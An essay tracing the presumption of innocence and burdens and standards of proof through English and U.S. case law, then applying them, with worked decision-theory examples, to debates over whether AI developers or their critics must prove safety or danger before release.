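# The presumption of innocence in arguments about AI risk

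## What the presumption of innocence requires in law, and where it stops

In criminal trials, the presumption of innocence means that a court must treat the accused as innocent until the prosecution proves guilt. The accused need not prove anything, and goes free if the prosecution's evidence falls short, even if the jurors strongly suspect guilt. The rule comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) because people disagree over who should have to prove what before anyone releases or restricts a system.

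A presumption is a rule about what a court takes as true until someone brings enough evidence against it. The burden of proof is the duty to establish a disputed claim, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence falls short. Under the presumption of innocence, the court starts by treating the defendant as innocent, and the prosecution bears the burden of proving guilt. The United Nations included the presumption in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and many national constitutions contain it, though the United States Constitution does not mention it explicitly.

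### Where the rule came from

Accounts of the rule's history usually begin with a Roman maxim, *ei incumbit probatio qui dicit, non qui negat* ("proof lies on the one who asserts, not the one who denies"). It appears in the Digest (22.3.2), the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian had compiled in the sixth century. The compilers credited it to the jurist Julius Paulus, who lived about three hundred years earlier. The maxim is a general rule of evidence and doesn't mention crime or innocence.

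The maxim that a person is innocent until proven guilty comes from medieval church law. Ben Peterson, in an essay for the site Constituting America, reports that the legal historian Kenneth Pennington credits the first clear version to Jean Lemoine (Johannes Monachus), a French cardinal and church lawyer who died in 1313. Lemoine, drawing on an earlier ruling of Pope Innocent III, wrote that anyone is presumed innocent unless proven guilty (*item quilbet presumitur innocens nisi probetur nocens*). The English barrister William Garrow coined at most the English wording, nearly five centuries later, when he spoke of the accused as "presumed innocent until proven guilty" in a 1791 trial at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A popular story credits him with originating the phrase, and Phrase Finder's *Innocent until proven guilty* records a 2009 broadcast interview in which the interviewer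 and a scriptwriter agreed that he had coined it.

The phrase "presumption of innocence" entered English law books late. In *Coffin v. United States* (1895), the U.S. Supreme Court justices cited an 1851 article whose writer had found no express mention of the presumption in common-law books before 1802. The justices thought the date unimportant because they believed English courts had followed the practice from the earliest times. The evidence they gave doesn't justify their confidence. Their Roman passages mostly recommend mercy in doubtful cases, and several of their English ones are sayings about how many guilty people should escape for each innocent person punished, the best known being Blackstone's "ten". The judge they quoted who plainly named a presumption of innocence did so in 1817.

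*Coffin* concerned two men accused of helping the president of an Indianapolis bank to misapply its money. The trial judge explained reasonable doubt to the jury at length but refused to mention the presumption of innocence, and for this among other errors the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that the presumption is evidence that the law supplies in the accused's favor, while reasonable doubt is the state of mind that the evidence produces. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), the Court's majority instead described the presumption as a doctrine that allocates the burden of proof and may also serve to warn jurors against inferring guilt from an arrest or an indictment. The later account seems easier to defend, because a presumption, unlike a fingerprint or an alibi, gives the jury no information about what the accused did.

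The leading English case is *Woolmington v. DPP* (1935), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Reginald Woolmington, a 21-year-old farm worker, took a sawn-off gun to the house where his estranged wife was living, and she died of a gunshot wound. He told the jury that he had meant to threaten suicide and that the gun had gone off by accident. The trial judge, following a 1762 textbook by Sir Michael Foster, instructed the jurors that once the Crown had proved the killing, Woolmington had to satisfy them that it was something less than murder. They convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death. Viscount Sankey, the Lord Chancellor, found no authority for this rule earlier than Foster's book. He held that the prosecution had to prove guilt, a duty he called the "one golden thread" in the web of English criminal law, and that Woolmington needed only to raise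 a doubt. His colleagues agreed, and the Lords quashed the conviction.

Sankey kept two exceptions: an accused person who pleads insanity must prove it, and Parliament may create others by statute. *‘Well, the burden never shifts, but it does’* (Crosby, 2022) treats the judgment as evidence of political pressures on an appeals system that was then less than thirty years old. That is a reason to be cautious about Sankey's claim that the principle had always been part of English criminal law.

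### Three rules that people run together

A simple theft trial shows how the presumption of innocence differs from related concepts. Suppose a prosecutor charges Anna with stealing a bicycle. A police officer saw her riding it an hour after it disappeared, but she says the owner lent it to her.

Under the Digest maxim, whoever asserts something must prove it. The prosecutor must therefore prove the theft, but read literally, the maxim also requires Anna to prove her claim that there was a loan.

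The presumption of innocence spares her this, because it protects the accused whatever she asserts. The prosecutor has to prove that she took the bicycle dishonestly, and he has not done so if the loan remains a real possibility. Woolmington likewise asserted an accident, and the Lords refused to make him prove it. The insanity exception, by contrast, restores something close to the Roman rule.

*In dubio pro reo*, "when in doubt, for the accused", applies at the end of the trial. The Milanese jurist Egidio Bossi spelled out the phrase in the sixteenth century, although the idea is much older. If the jurors have heard everyone and think that Anna probably stole the bicycle, but still have doubts because of the loan, they must acquit. A legal system could adopt this rule without the full presumption of innocence. It could make Anna explain herself first, hold her silence against her, and still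 acquit her if doubt remained at the end. The Roman passages in *Coffin* about doubtful cases mostly express this rule, so they do little to show that Roman courts presumed innocence.

### The parts of the rule in a theft trial

The presumption of innocence, as courts apply it, combines with several other rules that lawmakers can set separately.

The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a court to consider a question. If the prosecutor shows only that a bicycle is missing and that Anna was in the neighbourhood, the judge can end the case without asking the jury for a verdict. The officer's testimony that she was riding it an hour later is enough for the case to continue. Anna then has a practical reason to offer some evidence of the loan, and lawyers often say that the burden has "shifted" to her. Sankey complained in *Woolmington* that the old books used the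 word "onus" both for the next step in proving a case and for its conclusion. On possession of stolen goods, he quoted an American judge who had written in 1902 that a so-called presumption of guilt means only that the jury would be justified in convicting. If Anna says nothing, the jurors may convict her, but they do not have to.

The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker to the required standard, and in the theft trial it stays with the prosecutor throughout. Sankey's reason was partly that the jury should decide the verdict. If a judge could announce halfway through that the prosecution had made its case and that the accused must now prove her innocence or lose, the judge would be deciding it instead.

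The law also sets a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be. In a criminal trial, the standard is proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The trial judge in *Coffin* described such a doubt as "an honest, substantial misgiving" that arises from the proof or the lack of it, and he told jurors to disregard doubts based on conjecture or sympathy. Because absolute certainty is not required, the prosecutor need not rule out the possibility that a stranger swapped two identical bicycles overnight, unless some evidence suggests it.

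The last element, the interim rule, determines what the law allows while the question is undecided. Anna's trial may be weeks away, and neither the burden nor the standard of proof determines whether she spends those weeks at home or in a cell. The U.S. federal law in force at the time of *Bell* required judges to release most defendants on a promise to return or an unsecured bond, unless that would not reasonably assure their appearance at trial. A person presumed innocent could therefore be lawfully held in jail because she might run away.

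### Where the rule stops

If the owner of the bicycle sues Anna for its price, the owner must show only that she more likely than not took it, a standard that American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. A civil court can therefore order her to pay even if a jury has acquitted her of theft. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference by who bears the risk of a mistake. The two sides share that risk roughly equally in a private dispute about money, while society takes on almost all of it in a criminal trial. American courts use a middle standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for allegations of fraud and for deportation, among other things. The justices admitted that they had no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the three standards, and that the middle one is probably the hardest to grasp. They thought the choice of standard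 mattered anyway, in part for what it expresses about the value of individual liberty.

The rule also does not apply before the trial starts. In *Bell*, inmates at a federal jail in New York complained mostly about daily conditions, such as having two people in rooms built for one. The lower courts sided with the detainees awaiting trial, holding that because the law presumed them innocent, the jail could impose only restrictions that were inherent in confinement or justified by "compelling necessity". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that the presumption "has no application" to the rights of a detainee before trial. A separate protection bars the government from punishing someone whom no court has found guilty, but a restriction reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as security, does not by itself count as punishment. Neither side disputed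 that the government may detain people to secure their presence at trial, so the case settled how a jail may treat them and left open what other reasons might justify holding them.

Eight years later the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987) took up one of those reasons, future danger. A 1984 statute allowed federal judges to hold an arrested person before trial if the government showed at a hearing, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would reasonably assure the safety of others. Prosecutors used it against Anthony Salerno, whom they described as the boss of the Genovese crime family. The justices upheld the law by six votes to three. They classed the detention as regulation rather than punishment because Congress had meant it to prevent harm. They also noted that the law covered only certain serious charges, gave the detainee a lawyer and a prompt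 hearing, and operated alongside statutory time limits on bringing a case to trial. "In our society liberty is the norm," Rehnquist wrote, with detention before trial as a carefully limited exception. Because the challengers had attacked the statute as a whole, they had to show that it could never be applied validly, so the ruling does not approve every detention under it.

Justice Marshall's dissent rests on the presumption of innocence, and its central argument is hard to dismiss. If the government proves that a defendant is dangerous and holds him until trial, and the jury then acquits, everyone agrees that it must release him, although the evidence of danger has not changed. Yet the law regards him as just as innocent before his trial as after his acquittal. The untried charge must therefore have justified the detention, and the presumption forbids treating a charge as evidence. The majority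 opinion partly answers this. Congress had found that people arrested for these offences are far more likely than others to commit dangerous acts after arrest, so the charge narrows the group whom a judge may consider detaining. That explains why Congress limited detention to people charged with these offences, but it does not show that a charge can justify detention while the law still presumes it to be untrue.

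The commitment in *Addington* did not depend on a criminal charge. Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. He conceded that he was mentally ill and disputed only that he was probably dangerous. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was sufficient, while Addington wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt. All eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part chose the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence. They held that a preponderance was too little because a wrongly committed person loses far more than the state does by a wrong release, and because a jury might commit someone on the basis of a few isolated instances of odd behaviour. They held that the criminal standard was too much because commitment is not punishment, doctors and relatives can notice a mistake and correct it later, and a seriously ill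 person who goes without treatment is not simply better off free.

Their remaining reason was the difficulty of proving future danger. Whether Anna took the bicycle is a question about a past event, and the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the criminal standard works because it addresses "specific, knowable facts". A finding that a person will be dangerous depends on how experts interpret the facts, and the justices doubted that a state could ever prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court was more confident in *Salerno*, where the majority repeated an earlier remark that a prediction of criminal conduct is not "inherently unattainable". The two statements are compatible, since both cases ended with a standard of clear and convincing evidence, but they show how little the Court had settled about the reliability of such predictions. That standard does not apply to every finding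 of danger. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the Court accepted a preponderance of the evidence, a lower standard, for committing people whom a criminal court had acquitted as insane, reasoning that the worry about isolated odd behaviour was weaker in their case.

Critics have disputed that uncertainty justifies a lower standard of proof. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a law review article on *Addington*, contends that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislatures. The objection has force, because weak evidence of danger can equally be a reason to let the person go. The Court answered that any workable standard, even proof beyond a reasonable doubt, is a compromise between what can be proved and what protects the individual. To guarantee error-free convictions, it reasoned, a state would have to prove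 guilt beyond all doubt.

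## Who is presumed innocent when the rule is applied to AI

People on both sides of the AI debate borrow the language of the criminal trial, usually without saying how the borrowed rule would work. Four questions bring out most of what is missing:

- Who or what is the accused: a company, a particular model, one use of it, or a whole type of technology?
- What exactly must someone prove, and how strongly?
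- Who has to prove it, and to whom?
- What may the developer do in the meantime?

### Freedom by default

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended "permissionless innovation", a policy of allowing new technology by default and restricting it only once someone makes a strong case against it. He told Jared Meyer, who interviewed him about his book on the subject in *Entrepreneurs Should Be Innocent Until Proven Guilty*, that "innovators should be innocent until proven guilty". *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) applies the same rule to AI.

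Thierer's main reason is that people learn by trial and error. Engineers find faults by watching their designs fail, so a rule that forbids release until they have removed every fault stops them from finding faults. He adds that regulators who write rules in advance will restrict some harmless products and still miss harms nobody foresaw. The public never sees the products that such rules prevent, so their loss is easy to overlook. If a product hurts people, he would rely mostly on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer-protection law.

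Thierer presumes innovators innocent in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* of March 2025, and innovation itself innocent in his 2022 essay. He places the burden of proof on critics, who must use a risk analysis that weighs costs against benefits, and developers may release their products in the meantime. He is less clear about how much critics must prove. The essay lists six features of a harm that could justify the strictest controls: high probability, tangibility, immediacy, irreversibility, catastrophic scale "or" a direct threat to people's lives. In the interview, he joined the first five with "and". Wording in an interview may be inexact, but the difference matters for an unlikely, irreversible catastrophe, which worries many advocates of precaution. Such a catastrophe would justify strict controls only if the conditions are joined with "or". Thierer's argument from learning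 is also weakest in this case, because people can learn from a failure only if they are still able to correct it. He accepts this point for autonomous weapons, but thinks the vast majority of AI products are nothing like them.

In September 2025, Thierer (2025) told a U.S. House subcommittee that European regulation treats technology entrepreneurs as guilty "of some theoretical future crime". He wanted Congress to block state rules on the most capable models but let a federal standards agency oversee their safety.

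A year later he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a much stricter proposal in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They objected to the bill's prison sentences of up to 20 years and its indefinite pause on advanced AI development. According to Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal regulator had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Until then, a developer with good evidence of safety would have to wait as long as one with none.

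John Stuart Mill defended a more general presumption of liberty in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He began with murder trials, where the accuser must prove guilt, and history, where anyone who says the siege of Troy took place must produce evidence. In practical matters, he argued, the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict liberty: "The à priori presumption is in favour of freedom and impartiality." Mill was arguing against laws that barred women from professions and public office, and he complained that his opponents would not apply this rule to his case.

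A company's wish to sell software is a weaker case, even on Mill's principles. In *On Liberty* (1859) he called trade a social act, which society may in principle regulate. He thought the principle of individual liberty did not settle how far the state should control adulterated goods or dangerous workplaces. He still held that, other things being equal, leaving people to themselves is better than controlling them. He would probably have asked for a good reason before any restriction on AI, but not for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

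### Proof of safety first

The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed the opposite default in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), and called it "unlawfulness by default". Developers of certain AI systems would have to show that their technology is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that it has a legitimate legal basis and purpose. Using a system before its developer had shown this would be illegal. These are everyday harms, and some are easier to test for than a catastrophe. But a developer cannot prove that a system is "not unfair" until someone decides how much unfairness is too much.

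In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months while they and outside experts wrote shared safety protocols. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the protocols were meant to ensure that systems following them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal law, where a reasonable doubt frees the accused, but here it would count against the developer. The major laboratories did not pause, and the proposed pause had little connection to the standard anyway, because six months could pass without anyone meeting it.

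Kretschmer and colleagues themselves preferred to rely on liability. They argued that firms liable for breaches of the law would need to know what data their systems used and how to retrain them after a breach. Under liability, a system generally stays in use until someone shows a breach of the law.

Also in 2023, Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, noticed that some people who test models for dangerous abilities thought a company should be free to release a model as long as one respected team of evaluators could find nothing wrong with it. He argued instead that the developer should have to produce evidence of safety, and that a government body, or one approved by the government, should review it. When evaluators have to prove danger, poor tests make release more likely, so the developer has little reason to pay for better ones. Under Wasil's rule, poor tests would delay release, which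 led some readers to object that it would amount to a ban.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) develops the idea in more detail. A regulator would list the kinds of harm that matter and set an acceptable probability for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities keep the risk below that level. The paper's illustrative thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The approach is modeled partly on nuclear regulation, which requires reactor designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Such a claim is easier to judge than the claim that a system is "safe", because it specifies the harm and its probability. However, the AI thresholds don't include a time period, so 1 in 100,000 could mean per year or per model, which are different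 limits.

More recent proposals concern a level of ability instead of a particular system. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks, to be lifted only after "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The accused is a technology that did not yet exist, and the statement does not say who should produce the evidence. Public buy-in is a matter of consent, so a developer could convince every scientist that its system would be safe and still not be allowed to build it.

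On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The plan therefore combines both defaults, because laboratories would be free to develop AI up to the limit but would have to prove safety to go beyond it.

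Which models need proof then depends on how the laboratories measure ability. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of the rival company Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a laboratory could stay under the limit with a model that should require proof.

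### Why the wording of a claim does not settle who must prove it

Suppose a company plans to release a model that helps chemists design molecules. The company says the model is safe. A critic says it is dangerous because it could help someone make a nerve agent. The Digest maxim puts the burden of proof on whoever asserts, and both have asserted something. Either side can also rephrase its claim as a denial ("it is not dangerous" or "it is not safe").

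Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the existing situation doesn't help much, because the company wants to change what people can do with a computer and the critic may want to change the law. In Anna's trial, the prosecutor bears the burden because of a choice to protect people from wrongful conviction, not because of how the charge is worded. Anyone who borrows the rule for AI has to make a similar choice and defend it, for example by comparing the harm of releasing a dangerous model with the harm of blocking a safe one.

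Both sides can also fall into the argument from ignorance, which treats a claim as true because nobody has disproved it, or as false because nobody has proved it. One side might argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing, and the other that it is dangerous because the company cannot show that it is safe. A burden of proof avoids this mistake as long as people use it only to decide what to do. Jurors can acquit Anna without finding that the owner lent her the bicycle, and a regulator can refuse a licence without finding that the model is dangerous.

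Failing to find something can still be good evidence that it isn't there, depending on how well people looked. Suppose experts put the chance that the chemistry model has a dangerous ability at 20%, and the tests never give a false alarm. If the tests detect the ability nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.82). If they detect it only three times out of ten, the chance is still about 15% (0.14 ÷ 0.94). Wasil's objection is therefore much stronger against weak tests than against thorough ones.

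The same calculation applies to a developer who fails to prove safety. Suppose only one safe model in twenty could pass the required demonstration with existing methods, and no dangerous model could. A failure raises the chance of danger from 20% to only about 21% (0.20 ÷ 0.96). The regulator may still be right to refuse release if releasing a dangerous model would be bad enough, but it should not cite the failure as evidence that the model is dangerous.

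### How regulating AI differs from a trial

A trial such as Anna's concerns a past event, but an unreleased model may not have harmed anyone. Thierer's phrase "theoretical future crime" makes this point, but it also undermines his own slogan. If guilt requires a completed harm, every new product is innocent until it hurts someone, and even his exception for autonomous weapons no longer holds. When courts have judged future danger, as in *Addington* and *Salerno*, they have accepted less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

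A defender of the comparison can reply that the law also punishes people for creating a risk. A drunk driver commits an offence even without hitting anybody. A critic could likewise accuse a developer of exposing the public to more risk today than is permitted, and the thresholds in *Affirmative safety* would allow roughly this kind of accusation. The critic would then have a present act to prove, but the evidence is still much poorer than it is for drunk driving. Researchers have studied many crashes to learn how alcohol affects driving, while nobody has a comparable record of new models helping people to build weapons.

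The presumption of innocence also protects a person. A wrongly convicted defendant may lose her liberty and her reputation, while a model that stays on a company's computers loses nothing. In his March 2023 study for the R Street Institute, Thierer described "guilty until proven innocent" as a standard "generally shunned as unfair to individuals", but he wanted to protect "algorithmic innovations" from it. The best reply is that developers and users have rights even if products do not. Code and model outputs may count as speech, for instance, so officials who block a model before anyone has shown harm may be restricting speech.

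These rights are a good reason to demand grounds for a restriction, and probably a chance to contest it. They don't by themselves put the whole burden on the critic. A surgeon has rights too, yet she must pass examinations before she operates, and few people would say the examiners presume her guilty. A developer charged with breaking a law like the one Sanders and Casar propose would still be presumed innocent at trial, even though the law itself required safety reviews.

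The balance of power also differs. In *Woolmington* the Crown, with its police and lawyers, was trying to hang a 21-year-old farm worker. In arguments about AI, the accused are often among the richest companies in the world, and those who would have to prove danger may be academics or small nonprofits with limited access to the models. Placing the burden of proof on the critics in that situation would protect the stronger party.

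The government can still overpower a large company, as Anthropic found in June 2026. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the U.S. Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most advanced models. Anthropic responded by shutting the models down for every customer, and did not restore them until July 1, according to an account Lawfare published in October 2026. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Neil Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, objected that a few officials had acted on concerns they neither published nor explained.

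Their complaint is convincing, but it is mostly about procedure. Chilson and Thierer asked Congress for a law with clear standards and transparent procedures, and such a law could protect companies from arbitrary orders whichever side has the burden of proof. Thierer also worries that paperwork favours large firms over small ones, which is a more direct objection to the burden itself. A rule that a rich company can easily satisfy might keep a start-up out of the market.

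The developer also holds most of the evidence. *Affirmative safety* draws on technical evidence about how a model behaves, what happens inside it, and how the developer trained it. Outsiders who can use the model can study its behaviour, but they usually need the developer's help to study its internals and training. In a trial, holding most of the evidence would not by itself justify reversing the burden of proof. The prosecutor must still prove that Anna stole the bicycle, even though she knows better than anyone how she got it.

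English criminal law makes an exception that resembles licensing. In *R v Turner* (1816), the judges required a carrier caught with pheasants and hares to show that he was qualified to have them, partly because the prosecutor would otherwise have had to rule out each of about ten possible qualifications. In *R v Edwards* (1975), the Court of Appeal applied a similar rule to a man accused of selling alcohol without a licence. It based the rule on the wording of the statute, which banned the activity except for licence-holders, rather than on the accused's better knowledge of the facts. However, proving that a new AI system is safe is harder than producing a licence.

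Thierer would reply that much of the evidence does not exist before release, because developers learn how a product fails only when people use it. That is true of many faults, but it does not excuse a company from disclosing what its own tests have found. Lawmakers could require this disclosure without making developers prove safety, by giving developers the burden of production and leaving the government with the burden of persuasion. A company would have to hand over its test results and training records, but if the evidence proved inconclusive, it could still release the model.

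## How to set the standard of proof from the costs of error

A regulator that bears the burden of persuasion also needs to know how strong its evidence must be. Courts describe their standards of proof in words and rarely attach numbers to them. A regulator can use decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, to calculate a numerical standard from the harm that each kind of mistake would do.

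### Deriving the threshold

The jurors in Anna's trial can make two mistakes. They can convict her although she is innocent, at a cost C, or acquit her although she is guilty, at a cost A. Suppose they think the probability that she is guilty is p. The expected cost of a choice is the cost of the mistake multiplied by its probability, so convicting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and acquitting one of p × A. Convicting is the better choice when

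p × A > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + A).

If a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which fits the civil standard of "more likely than not". If the wrongful conviction is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The law professor John Kaplan published this argument in 1968, and Ligertwood works through it with the same ten-to-one example in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976).

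The ten comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". His ratio counts people, and some lawyers have read it as a target of ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. Kaplan's formula needs a ratio of costs, so using Blackstone's number in it means interpreting his ratio as one of costs. According to *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025), Voltaire spoke of two guilty people and Benjamin Franklin of a hundred, which would give thresholds of 67% and 99%.

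DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, not necessarily ten to one. The ratio depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries distinguish them from the innocent. If 1,000 defendants each had a 95% probability of guilt, jurors using the threshold would convict them all, including about 50 innocent people, and there would be no wrongful acquittals. If the probability were 80% for each, they would acquit everyone, including about 800 guilty people.

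The formula also leaves out the value of correct verdicts. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), corrected this by measuring each mistake against the right decision in the same case. C becomes the difference in value between acquitting and convicting an innocent person, and A the difference between convicting and acquitting a guilty one. Jellema gives an example in which a correct acquittal is worth 0, a correct conviction 1, a wrongful acquittal −1 and a wrongful conviction −10. C is then 10 and A is 2, so the threshold falls to 10/12, or 83%. Other reasonable values for correct verdicts give thresholds from 55% to 95%, even if a wrongful conviction remains ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

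### Applying it to a model

For the company that plans to release a chemistry model, the equivalent of a conviction is a restriction on the model. Suppose that restricting a safe model causes a loss of 1 unit, releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 100, and correct decisions cause no loss. The regulator should then restrict the model if the probability that it is dangerous is above 1/101, or about 1%.

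If experts put that probability at 5%, releasing the model has an expected loss of 5 (0.05 × 100) and restricting it has an expected loss of 0.95 (0.95 × 1). The regulator should therefore restrict the model even though it is 95% likely to be safe. This calculation assumes for simplicity that restricting a dangerous model causes no loss. In reality, its users would lose whatever it does well, but if that loss were also 1 unit, the threshold would only rise from 1/101 to 1/100.

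Now suppose the regulator can buy a test for 0.2 units that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe, so 10 dangerous models and 855 safe ones pass. A model that passes then has a 1.16% chance of being dangerous (10 ÷ 865), which is still above the threshold. The regulator should restrict the model whether or not it passes, so buying the test would waste money.

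If the test catches 95% of dangerous models, 2.5 in every 1,000 models tested are dangerous but pass. A model that passes then has a 0.29% chance of being dangerous (2.5 ÷ 857.5), which is now low enough to justify release. The total expected loss is 0.545: 0.2 for the test, 0.25 for the dangerous models it misses and 0.095 for the safe ones it flags.

| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Release without testing | 5 |
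| Restrict without testing | 0.95 |
| Buy the 80% test and release models that pass | 1.295 |
| Buy the 80% test and restrict every model | 1.15 |
| Buy the 95% test and release models that pass | 0.545 |

With these costs, a pass justifies release only if the test catches more than about 83% of dangerous models, and the test is worth running only if it catches more than about 87%. The example assumes that the detection rate is known, but it is less certain for present AI tests. Two thirds of the models that the better test flags are safe. A criminal court could not convict on such evidence, but the regulator is right to act on it, because a one-in-three chance of danger is far above the 1% threshold.

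The threshold also determines who loses when there is no further evidence. With the experts' estimate at 5%, the regulator restricts the model unless the developer can lower that estimate, so the developer in effect bears the burden of proof. If the experts had started at 0.5%, the regulator would allow release unless a critic could raise the estimate.

### Precautionary rules

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before it is certain. Some of its supporters object directly to the presumption of innocence. A handbook that California's environmental protection agency included in an appendix (CalEPA, 2003) says that risky activities and their products are "considered innocent until proven guilty", and that chemicals often seem to have more rights than citizens.

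The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This does not reverse the burden of proof. A government following Principle 15 could not require regulators to be certain, but it could still require them to show that a threat is serious and that their measures are worth the cost.

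The Science & Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* (1998) places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, whenever the activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment. But it doesn't set a standard of proof, so an AI developer might have to show only that its system is probably not dangerous, or might have to show that the risk is below 1%.

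Thierer opposes precaution as the default for AI because it would block useful products. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the law professor Cass Sunstein makes the more basic objection that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Read literally, they end up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". For example, if the chemistry model would help to find new medicines, banning it also threatens human health, so under such a principle whoever proposes the ban should have to prove that it is safe. Sunstein thinks people overlook this partly because they feel a loss more keenly than a gain they never received.

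Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden makes it clear to firms that they must research the risks of their products. That is an advantage, and lawmakers can avoid the paralysis by requiring proof only for specific activities, such as releasing a new model. But they would still have to justify their choice of activities, and Sunstein argues that they cannot do so by appealing to precaution alone.

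*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends a narrower version of the precautionary principle, under which it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) applies this version to AI and concerns situations where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The threshold formula cannot be used in these situations because it requires a value for p. One alternative is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

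The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either get $100 or get shot. In the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks wiser. Following John Rawls, Gardiner recommends the rule only when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and face a worst outcome they could hardly accept. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

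The condition that the possible gains be unimportant is the hardest to meet for AI. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case may also eliminate large benefits, or "miracles", and may create new risks. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases would regard the possible gains as important.

A rough range of probabilities is often enough for a decision. If experts put the chance of danger between 2% and 10%, the whole range is above the 1% threshold and the regulator should restrict the model. If the range runs from 0.1% to 10%, the formula does not settle whether to restrict it. For irreversible harms, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) suggests that regulators who lack information should pay for an "option" to prevent the harm later. A limited release might provide one, as long as the developer can still withdraw the model.

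### Disputes about the numbers

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that nobody had reliable estimates of the chance that a new model would cause a catastrophe. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) nevertheless put the current risk from AI well into double-digit percentages, and thought developers should have to show that the risk was small before releasing a model. He contrasted his view with that of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance that continued AI development leads to human extinction.

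In the formula, a 2% threshold means that a missed catastrophe is only 49 times as bad as needless restriction. This seems low for extinction, but Aaronson's reason is that other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. For him, needless restriction could itself contribute to a catastrophe. His limit also covers AI development as a whole. Häggström points out that if each new model separately carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases. (With independent risks, it takes 35.)

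A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would seem to rule out almost any product with that risk. Häggström takes this figure seriously but does not think it settles the question, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. If the harm of a catastrophe is infinite, the threshold is zero, and no evidence could justify a release.

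Patients may also die while the regulator waits if the chemistry model would have led to a new medicine, so a cost of 1 for needless restriction could be far too low. If that cost were 10, the threshold would rise to about 9%. At a 5% chance of danger, restriction would then have an expected loss of 9.5, and the regulator should release the model. At that same 5% chance, release becomes the better choice once needless restriction costs more than about 5.3 units. But delaying a restriction can be deadly too, and Sunstein gives the coronavirus pandemic as an example.

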